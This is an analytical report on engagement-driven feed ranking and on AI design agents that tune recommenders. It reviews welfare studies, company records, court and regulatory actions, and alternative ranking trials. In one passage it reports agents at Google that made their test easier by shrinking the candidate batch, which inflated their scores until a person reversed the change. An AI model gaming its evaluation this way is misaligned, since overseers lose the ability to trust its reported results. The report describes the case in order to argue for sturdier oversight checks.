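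A design agent that can edit a reward could raise total engagement by giving more weight to either reposts or replies. If the pattern holds, giving more weight to reposts would bring the feed closer to people's values, while giving more weight to replies would take it further away.

### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

Other researchers have tested what happens when people stop using a service altogether. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks.

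Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Staying off Facebook improved a combined index of the three by 0.060 SD. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

These effects are small. Averaged across both platforms and all three questions, the improvement is equivalent to about four people in a hundred moving up one step on a five-step scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Allcott and colleagues compare the effects with a review of 419 trials, in which psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by an average of 0.27 SD. Quitting Facebook had about 22% of that effect and quitting Instagram about 15%.

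The effect may be larger for some people than the average. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and they looked at several groups, so the result needs replication. But it fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, and an A/B test on all users can easily miss an effect concentrated in one group.

The experiment also compared Facebook and Instagram mainly with other apps rather than with time offline. People who left Facebook used it 37 minutes less per day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it 20 minutes less, and their total didn't detectably change. The benefit therefore came mostly from replacing one app with others, some of which also rank by engagement. Staying off all of them might help people more, or it might cut them off from things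 they value.

Participants were also an unusual group. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and the researchers admitted only those willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. This excluded people who valued Facebook at more than that, and they might well have felt worse without it.

Ranking isn't the only possible source of the harm, either. Allcott and colleagues cite earlier research that found Facebook worsened students' mental health when it arrived at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed.

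Welfare depends on whether people spend their time as they mean to, as well as on their emotional state. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song examined this in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They temporarily paid people to use social media less, and use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it was partly habit. Use also fell substantially when people could set limits on their own future screen time, suggesting that they had been spending longer on their phones than they wanted to.

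This is probably the best evidence that users would rather not have spent some of the extra time a feed gains from them. It concerns the last minutes of a session rather than the whole service, so it is closer to a design agent's work than the deactivation study is. But the limits changed how long people watched, not what the feed showed them, and people may be happy to spend an extra minute on a better video.

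### Users who would pay to remove the app

People may keep using a service because they value it, or because they don't want to be the only one not using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment that separates these two reasons. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, and the answers could determine real offers of money.

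| Users' average valuation of four weeks off | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting when other participants on campus are asked to quit too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus quits, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 90% of users put a positive value on access when everyone else stayed. When the choice was to remove the app for the whole group, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on keeping it. Non-users were willing to pay even more than users to have everyone quit. Among users who wished the app away, the most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. An earlier paper on the experiment, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), concludes that the apps make people better off by the standard economic measure,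 but worse off once that measure includes the harm to non-users.

This weakens the argument that return visits measure welfare. A student who would have to be paid $55 to leave TikTok will open it every day, and the company will record a loyal user, even though the same student may be willing to pay for TikTok to disappear. In terms of Kleinberg and colleagues' model, other people's use has made staying off the app worse, so people put up with a worse feed.

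A/B tests miss this harm too. If a new ranking makes people in the test group post and watch more, their friends feel pressure to join in, but those friends may be in the other group or not on the app at all. Comparing the two groups then understates the harm or leaves it out.

The students' answers aren't fully consistent, however. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, although 60% put a negative value on it in the campus experiment. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, but only 46% gave it a negative value. Four weeks off on one campus is not the same as a world without the app, but the gaps suggest that people find these valuations difficult. College students may also feel more social pressure than other users. And the experiment was about whether an app should exist. If people mainly joined because their friends had, the results would be much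 the same whether the feed was ranked well or badly.

### A further small rise

To estimate the correlation the theory depends on, a study would have to measure how each of many small ranking changes affected both engagement and welfare. None of these studies did that. The comparison between Twitter's ranking and a chronological feed gives a single data point for the combined effect of years of ranking changes.

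A total like that can hide the effect of recent launches. Suppose the first 100 of a ranking's 200 launches raised people's ratings of posts by 0.16 SD, and the last 100 lowered them by 0.10 SD. The ranking would still beat a chronological feed by 0.06 SD, the difference Milli and colleagues found, even though the recent launches were harmful on average. It is just as possible that early launches lowered ratings by rewarding outrage and that later ones raised them as engineers corrected the problem.

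There is a reasonable case that further gains in engagement would do people good. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred those that the engagement ranking chose, which made them happier as well as angrier. The ranking's clear failure was with political posts, which made up about half of what Gauthier and colleagues found in X's feeds. Allcott and colleagues cite a figure of about 6% for the political share of content people viewed on Facebook in 2020. The services where design agents now work, such as YouTube's watch page and Kuaishou's main feed, may be closer to Facebook than to X in their share of political content, so engagement ranking probably serves users better there than the results from X suggest.

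The deactivation study offers some further support. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect of quitting between people who had used the platforms more than the median and those who had used them less. If extra time on a feed were mostly harmful, the heaviest users should have gained most. Students would also need to be paid about $2 a day to quit TikTok on their own, which seems unlikely to reflect only habit and social pressure. Even those who wished the app didn't exist gave entertainment as one reason for staying.

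Long-term retention can also be a better metric than raw time. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven platforms, who agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can improve retention. If people stay longer with a service that gives them what they say they want, finding such changes would help an agent maximise long-term retention.

The main reason to doubt that more engagement leaves users better off is that they may not want some of it. People set limits on their use when they can, so some of their time on a feed is unintended. An agent told to raise time in the app, as Kuaishou's was, gets the same credit for that time as for time users are glad to spend, and it can presumably increase unintended time more easily than it can find better videos. Other measures of engagement have similar problems. Counting replies rewards argument, and return visits include those of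 people who come back because everyone else does.

On balance, the experiments give more reason to worry about particular metrics than about engagement in general. Likes and reposts seem to be fairly good signs of what people value, and better ones than replies and time spent. That judgement comes from a few studies, mostly of one unusually political platform, and it doesn't tell us whether a new launch will leave users better or worse off on average.

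The effect of a single launch on users' emotional state is too small to measure, like the small losses that guardrails miss. Suppose, as a pessimistic guess, that Facebook's emotional harm is proportional to the time people spend on it, and that a given percentage of use does the same harm on Kuaishou's app. The 0.561% increase in app time from AgentX's eight main-feed changes would then worsen users' emotional state by about 0.0003 SD. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting that would take about 140 million survey answers in each group. A hundred such increases would compound to 75% more time in the app and a loss of about 0.045 SD, which an experiment with about 8,000 people in each group could detect.

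## Company records and official findings on engagement targets

Companies can run experiments of that size on their own users and have long tested ranking changes this way. Outsiders know some of the results because staff described them, an employee leaked them or lawyers obtained them for a trial. The best-documented cases are YouTube's change of metric in 2012 and Facebook's in 2018. People made both changes long before design agents existed, and each new metric had faults of its own.

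### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube first ranked videos largely by clicks. In the company post *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, explains that a misleading title or thumbnail attracts clicks even if viewers abandon the video within seconds. YouTube therefore added watch time to its ranking in 2012. Goodrow writes that views immediately fell by 20%, and that the company accepted the loss because it believed viewers were getting more value.

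Watch time then became a company-wide goal. In John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), Goodrow says YouTube aimed to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level in 2012. YouTube reached the goal that autumn. This required growth of about 78% a year, so teams had a strong reason to judge every change by its effect on watch time.

Some staff objected to the results. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, told the Guardian in 2018 that watch time had taken priority over everything else. He left in 2013, so he saw only the start of the focus on watch time. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that employees had warned managers for years about false and extreme videos, and that managers had been reluctant to act if doing so might reduce engagement. YouTube told the Guardian that it had since stopped ranking videos by watch time alone and had included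 satisfaction from 2016. It told Bloomberg that dealing with such videos had been its main focus for the past two years.

Goodrow calls the newer measure "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, counts the time as valued only if they give four or five, and uses a model to predict everyone else's ratings. A ten-minute video with two stars counts for nothing, while a three-minute video with five stars counts for three minutes. This deals with clickbait much better than raw watch time does, but it doesn't deal with people watching longer than they intended, because time spent on a five-star video at one in the morning still counts in full.

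Goodrow also writes that limiting salacious, tabloid-style videos reduced YouTube's watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, so an agent that keeps only changes that raise watch time would not have kept those limits. If the metrics are comparable, the loss was more than twice the site-wide gain from the design agents' seven watch-page changes.

### Facebook's points for interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. He justified the change with research that linked talking with friends and family to better well-being, and passive reading and watching to worse well-being. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

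*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments and other engagement had declined during 2017, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the service. The documents came from Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied thousands of pages before she left.

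Facebook measured MSI with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty. Four substantial comments therefore outscored a hundred likes, whether they came from an argument or a friendly conversation. Multipliers then adjusted the total for how close the people were to each other.

Researchers inside the company warned that misinformation and toxic or violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties complained that the change had pushed them towards attacking their opponents, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Politicians have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their tone, but a shift towards negative posts is what one would expect if people write what the ranking rewards.

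To reduce misinformation, Facebook staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the system expected to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts on civic and health topics. According to an internal note from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for "meaningful social interactions", was the company's main engagement metric.

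Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. In September 2020, the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

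A design agent told to raise engagement would have tested the same edit, found no gain and discarded it. Facebook made the change only because people had studied which content the angry reaction was promoting. A company could get an agent to keep such edits by also requiring it to reduce measured misinformation, but the company would have to suspect the problem first.

A Facebook spokesman told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. Zuckerberg argued in October 2021 that a company putting profit before people would not have made a change it knew would reduce time spent. That is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook simply maximised time spent, but he doesn't address the staff's complaint about the kind of engagement that replaced it.

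### How far to trust leaked documents

Internal documents are the best available evidence of what a company's staff knew, when they knew it and which options they rejected. They also contain results that no outsider could have produced, such as the effect of setting one weight to zero. They are weaker evidence of intent, because a memo gives one employee's view, and the note about Zuckerberg's condition is a colleague's account of his position.

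The main weakness of the leaked documents is that they may not be typical of the company's records, since Haugen chose which pages to copy and reporters chose which to publish. According to the best-known item, an internal slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It added that the slide covered twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and that for the other eleven, more of the girls who struggled with a problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook had an interest in stressing those eleven, and all twelve results were teenagers' own opinions of how Instagram affected them. Still, a reader who saw only the headline would have badly misjudged the slide, and nobody outside Meta can check the thousands of documents that Haugen didn't copy.

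### What courts have decided

Courts and regulators can demand documents instead of waiting for a leak. Their actions on engagement-driven design had reached very different stages by December 2026:

| Matter | What exists | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury verdict | Meta has appealed; Google has said it will |
| New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict and a judge's orders | Meta has said it will appeal |
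| Nearly all other US states against Meta | Allegations | Settlement announced in August, subject to court approval |
| Florida against Meta | Allegations | Florida plans to go to trial |
| European Commission and TikTok | Preliminary findings | No final decision |
| European Commission and Meta | Preliminary findings | No final decision |
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care | Legislation | Parliament passed it in November |

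The Los Angeles verdict came in March. The plaintiff, whom the court identified as Kaley or KGM, was 20 and said that using YouTube and Instagram from childhood had worsened her depression and other problems. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury, which was not unanimous, found both companies negligent in designing and running their services. The jury also found that they had failed to warn users of risks they knew about and had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". It set damages at $6 million, of which Meta's share is $4.2 million. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

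The verdict has little bearing on ranking. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields companies from liability for what their users post. The judge therefore told jurors to disregard the content Kaley saw, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains, and her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. A ranking formula does harm mainly through the posts it selects, so a claim against a reward function would depend much more on the kind of content those jurors had to ignore.

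The case also concerned only one person. Her lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, but not that it was the main cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, and YouTube cited data showing she had watched its short videos for an average of one minute a day. Thousands of similar claims are pending, and this one was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what the others are worth.

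A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million the day before the Los Angeles verdict. A judge later added $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, according to Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026).

The largest case ended without a verdict. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it deliberately designed features to addict children, and a federal trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the average yearly cost is under 1% of that. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish that the allegations were true.

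The terms of Meta's settlement apply only to teenagers in the United States. They include a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, hidden like counts and, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's $18 billion settlement to close US lawsuit*, an optional feed without personalised recommendations. None of these terms changes what Meta's ranking maximises, but the daily limit prevents it from gaining more of a teenager's time after two hours. Until then, the incentive to hold the teenager's attention is the same as before.

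Meta will pay only about 70% of the maximum unless TikTok and YouTube accept similar measures. This gives it a reason to press its rivals to change too, and if they do, Meta is less likely to lose teenagers to apps without limits.

### The European Commission's preliminary findings

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest services to assess and reduce the risks they create. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor properly reduced the risks from infinite scroll, autoplay and its recommender. According to Help Net Security's *TikTok under EU pressure to change its addictive algorithm* (2026), the company can examine the file and reply, and a board of national regulators gives its view before the Commission decides. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its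 worldwide turnover. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

The Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook in July. It said Meta had failed to take account of information about how long minors use the apps at night. Its suggested remedies included a recommender "less focused on engagement", according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of risking mental health with addictive designs*. Of all the official actions here, this comes closest to changing the recommender's objective, since the other remedies mostly add breaks and switches and would leave the ranking unchanged.

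In November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* addressed what TikTok's ranking selects. It describes "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The repetition can cause harm even if every video is acceptable on its own, so removing unacceptable videos doesn't solve the problem.

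These cases could still fail. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable and considers the decision better understood as strategy and symbolism. One difficulty is that the DSA has no rule against addictive design as such, so the Commission has to argue from general duties about risk. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the term "addictive design" first appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text this autumn, in the proposals for the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act.

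The Digital Fairness Act would let users switch off features such as endless scrolling. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, several members of the European Parliament object that an off switch leaves the burden on users, and the Socialist group wants non-personalised recommendations as the default. Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions.

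### Australia's right to opt out

Australia's government published a draft of its Digital Duty of Care bill in September 2026 and introduced the bill in October. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reported its passage on November 25. Platforms must let users opt out of recommendation algorithms and must cover "addictive tools" in yearly risk assessments. Fines can reach A$109 million or 5% of global revenue. The government needed the Greens' votes in the Senate and won them by adding a right for users to sue, according to *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (Information Age, 2026). The opposition says the law's concepts of harm are undefined.

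Under the September draft, platforms would have to offer the choice in a pop-up, and people who opted out would see posts from friends and accounts they follow. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* doubted that many people would opt out. The EU has required a similar option since 2023, but analysts told the newspaper that platforms had made it hard to find.

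Even a prominent off switch may do little for users' well-being. In the experiment on X, people who turned the algorithm off for seven weeks reported no detectable change in well-being. An opt-out also leaves the objective unchanged for everyone who keeps the algorithm on. It could even make the company's metrics look better, because the people who dislike the ranking most would no longer be in its A/B tests.

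### Which duties reach the objective

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. This covers the reward function, at least in outline, but doesn't clearly cover the north star metric, which isn't used to score posts. A platform could list likes, watch time and survey answers as its criteria without disclosing that it keeps only changes to the recommender that raise time in the app.

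Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess each year how the design of their recommenders affects risks to users, including risks to their physical and mental well-being, and to take effective steps against those risks. An objective that rewards compulsive use falls within that duty.

Platforms can meet the requirement to report risks with very little detail. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report, which rates the whole category of "Online Engagement Risks" as "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. The main safeguard is software that avoids showing too many similar videos in a row, but TikTok doesn't say how many is too many, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Its evidence for the lower rating includes figures on the removal of videos that broke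 its rules. Isola notes that these figures can't show whether the software works, because the software deals with videos that the rules allow.

### A ranking rule that changes every week

A design agent that changes a ranking rule weekly produces 52 versions between annual DSA assessments. Meta's CORAL, on its three-day cycle, produces about 120. The DSA also requires an assessment before a platform deploys any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. A launch that moves watch time by 0.05% would be unlikely to qualify, so a platform could release such changes for a whole year without a pre-deployment assessment.

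Disclosure has a different weakness, because a general description can stay true even when the rule changes. X could describe replies as an important signal both before and after it raised the weight on some of them from 5 to 20. YouTube's new reward factor, which apparently discounts inactive viewing, would also be covered by a phrase such as "how you engage with videos". Publishing every version would be more exact, but few people could read 52 formulas and work out what had changed for them.

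Regulators would do better to assess what stays fixed from week to week: the north star metrics, the guardrails and their limits, the parts of the system the agent may edit, and who can reject a change. To assess the combined effect of the changes, they could ask for results from a long-term holdout group, on welfare as well as engagement. Articles 34 and 35 seem broad enough to support such requests, though the Commission's findings so far concern features and outcomes, not how a company chooses its ranking.

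Design agents could make part of this work easier. Facebook's priorities became public through scattered memos that an employee copied. At YouTube, the agent's prompt and experiment journal already hold the same kind of information in one place. Article 40 of the DSA lets the Commission require the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders, and those two records would provide much of that explanation.

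Knowledge of harm could become harder to prove. The Los Angeles jury found that the companies knew of the risks, and Facebook's critics could quote staff who had studied angry reactions and recorded their findings. If an AI agent comes up with a harmful change and reviewers look only at the metrics that went up, nobody may record the harm. That could help a company in an American court, where failure to warn and malice depend on what people knew. It should help less under the DSA, because a platform that never looked for the harm has already failed in its duty to assess it.

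## Trials of other ranking objectives and of checks on automated changes

A company that wanted its feed to serve something other than engagement would have to find out how the new objective affects people's use of the service. Researchers have run several trials of other objectives on real feeds. Most target political hostility, partly because a language model can now recognise hostile posts quickly enough to rerank a feed while it loads.

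### Fewer hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment that 1,256 X users completed in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each new batch of posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence. The team counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four, and about a tenth of the posts in people's feeds did.

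After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, who then saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. By the end, this group rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale. In a parallel experiment, people who saw extra hostile posts rated it 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt about 5 points less angry and about 4 points less sad while reading, on a 100-point scale. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so this effect was probably brief.

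The team's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports no significant effect on likes, reposts, visits or time spent. The data are too imprecise to support its inference that any effect would be small. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These relative drops of 16% and 38% may be due to chance, but a study that can't distinguish a 38% drop from no change won't reassure a company that launches changes for a gain of 0.05%.

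### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and longer trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for ranking ideas, chose three winners and added two rankings of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the five rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit. The sample was 9,386 Americans, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own rankings.

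- "Uprank Bridging" moved up posts and comments that Google's classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" also moved down insults and outrage.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced political content with posts that broke with party stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- "Add News" inserted stories from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.
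- "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.

In the table, the first three effects are in standard deviations and the last two in minutes per day. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Reported experience | Well-being | Time on all three sites | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
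| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.26 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042\* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.06 | +0.48\* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064\* | +0.013 | +0.06 | +0.36\* |
| Add News | −0.044\* | −0.068\* | −0.016 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.30\* | −0.51\* |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. Reported experience, which covers things such as learning something useful or seeing something upsetting, got worse by 0.038 SD. The published standard errors imply P values of roughly 0.02 and 0.002. The team had ten primary outcomes, and a strict correction for ten tests would require a P value below 0.005. The evidence that experience got worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell.

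Well-being didn't detectably change. The 95% interval for the pooled effect was about −0.04 to +0.03 SD, which rules out an average benefit as large as the one from quitting Facebook in the deactivation study.

The abstract reports that the rankings increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, but that figure probably describes only the two bridging rankings. For every platform, the paper gives almost the same effect on time for all five rankings together as for those two alone, even though the other three had quite different effects. A simple average of the five estimates for X is about +0.13 minutes a day.

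None of the rankings reduced total time on the three sites by more than about 4%, which supports the team's view that a platform can make its feed less polarising without losing much of its audience. But companies launch changes for gains far smaller than 4%. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where people spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites, so the effects might be larger if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers' summary, acknowledges that the trial was too small to tell the rankings apart and that the team can't explain why X differed from the other platforms.

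In a third trial, researchers built their own feeds on Bluesky, a smaller network that allows this. They assigned 2,000 Americans to an engagement feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that after the 2024 election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The two groups posted, liked and shared about the same amount.

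This result is encouraging, but the comparison was with an engagement feed the researchers built themselves, and a platform's ranking, tuned over years, might be harder to outperform. A referee in Nature's *Peer Review File* also warned that the planned sample could detect effects on attitudes only down to about 0.10 SD. The referee noted that such effects tend to be much smaller, and that the studies that find them are at least ten times as large.

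### Approval from both sides

Diverse Approval is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other. In the trial, it had no significant effect on polarisation and cut time on X by about 17%. This was a weak test of bridging-based ranking because the system used a language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would like, not their actual approval.

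*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* reports that Facebook staff found in 2020 that content which drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than content which drew it from a politically uniform one. Twitter used the same principle to choose which user-written fact-checks to show, and its researchers found that people rated the chosen fact-checks as more helpful.

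Bridging can also demote subjects on which people disagree. Suppose 90% of one side and 10% of the other approve of a post about abortion, while half of each side approves of a recipe. Both posts average 50% approval, but a ranking that uses the lower of the two sides' figures gives the recipe 50% and the abortion post 10%. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues used data on 70 million links shared on Facebook and found that a simple form of bridging raised the quality of the top-ranked websites but also demoted controversial topics. A design agent told to maximise approval from both sides would probably learn to fill the feed with uncontroversial posts, such as recipes.

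### When engagement fell and later recovered

Many platforms also rank by quality signals, which rate the item itself, such as how informative or spammy it is. Using these signals often reduces engagement at first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* collects cases in which this early drop was misleading.

In an interview in Doerr's book, Goodrow says that watch time was down 0.5% three weeks after YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. After three months, he says, it had recovered and was higher than in a group without the change. In his 2021 post, he also reports that the demotion raised watch time, by 0.5% over two and a half months.

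In a test, Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

The workshop behind the report found that platforms usually test a launch for one or two weeks. A design agent that keeps whatever raises engagement would probably have rejected YouTube's change in a test that short. It would have counted the removal of Facebook's quality signals as a great success, since 0.4% is several times the largest site-wide gain from YouTube's agents.

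A fall in engagement doesn't always reverse. When Facebook gave people a partly chronological feed in 2018, they spent 3% less time on it after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent was about 20% lower on average over three months. Recovery seems more likely when a change removes things that people click on but later resent. YouTube's recovery was in watch time, which doesn't show that viewers were better off.

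### What surveys add to a ranking

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, such as whether a post was worth the reader's time. Few people answer, so a model predicts everyone else's answers. One platform estimated that the correlation between predicted and real answers was typically about 0.2.

Such a weak prediction can still help. If predictions and answers follow bell curves, people will rate the post with the best prediction out of a hundred about 0.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 if prediction were perfect. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

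Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was linked to long-term retention, but the report's contributors knew of no clear public evidence for this. Some surveys had no such link, and small changes in wording made a large difference. For example, people answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Would this post make people angry?"

### Letting users say what they want

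Asking users directly avoids some of this guesswork. In October 2026, Meta announced "Your algorithm", a tool that lets Facebook users list the topics they want in their feed and say in their own words what they want more or less of. Language models interpret the requests, and recommendations change within the same session. Meta combines the requests with what it infers from people's behaviour, so a request adds an input to the ranking but doesn't replace its objective.

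Meta has published no figures on how many people use the tool or whether it leaves them better off. At most platforms in the workshop, no more than a few percent of users used such controls. One platform had raised participation as much as tenfold by making controls easier to find. The default setting matters more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to change a setting to do so, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

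Hiding like counts is also the user control that comes closest to having a published welfare result. In an internal Instagram study, it reduced reports of unfavourable comparisons with other people by 2% but had no effect on general well-being.

"Your algorithm" would let the woman who watches until two in the morning ask for less gossip, but it wouldn't help her stop at midnight, because it deals only with what she sees.

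### An agent that made its test easier

Whatever the objective, a design agent may find a way to raise the score without improving the feed. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Google, where agents were improving a retrieval model. The model learns by picking the right item out of a batch, with the other items serving as wrong answers. In one session, the agents cut the batch from about 8,000 items to 1,000, and the scores rose because the test had become easier. A random guess would now put the right item in the top 50 about 5% of the time, up from about 0.6%. A person noticed, and the team reversed the change.

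A fixed evaluation set that the agents couldn't alter would have prevented this trick. Catching a change that really raises engagement but harms users requires other checks.

### Long-term holdout groups

A long-term holdout group, which stays on an old version of the service, would reveal the small and slow harms that single tests miss.

If the agents' launches raise viewing by 0.2%, keeping 1% of users off them reduces total viewing by only 0.002%. Engineers also have to keep the old ranker running and train it on fresh data, or the comparison will mostly measure the effect of outdated training data.

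The larger drawback is how long holdouts take. The holdouts at the workshop typically ran for six to twelve months, during which YouTube's agents could run 2,600 to 5,200 experiments. A holdout therefore reveals harm late and can't identify which launch caused it. Starting a new group each quarter would reduce the number of launches to check. But a holdout would still miss harms that affect both groups, such as a change in what people post.

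Measuring welfare this way is feasible for a large company. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.05 SD takes about 6,400 survey answers per group, which means surveying 320,000 users per group if one in fifty replies. Facebook ran a similar test in 2018. It surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking, compared them with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. If the groups were equal in size, the survey could have detected an effect of about 0.02 SD.

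No company has reported such a comparison for its design agents. Wang and colleagues compare YouTube's agents with human launches but describe no group that went without the agents' changes.

### A welfare measure with a veto

A company could also refuse any launch that harms a measure of welfare, however much engagement it brings. If its tests are small, the company will let nearly everything through if it blocks only launches shown to cause harm, but will block nearly everything if it requires evidence that there is no serious harm.

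A company would need about 160,000 answers in each group to rule out a fall of more than 0.01 SD in well-being. Kuaishou's agents produced about three launchable changes a week, so testing each one separately would take roughly a million answers a week. Few companies could collect that many without annoying their users. Applying the veto every few months to all recent launches together, using the holdout group, would require far fewer answers.

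Narrower measures are also easier to change and to test. The workshop's participants found that ranking changes seldom shift broad outcomes such as well-being by as much as 0.05 standard deviations, but can often change specific experiences, such as unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers. For a video feed, a company might ask whether people stayed longer than they meant to. It should also check the people most at risk, since a 1% average effect could come from a 10% effect on a tenth of users. YouTube researchers have tested a recommender designed to show less unhealthy content to the 5% of users who see the most of it.

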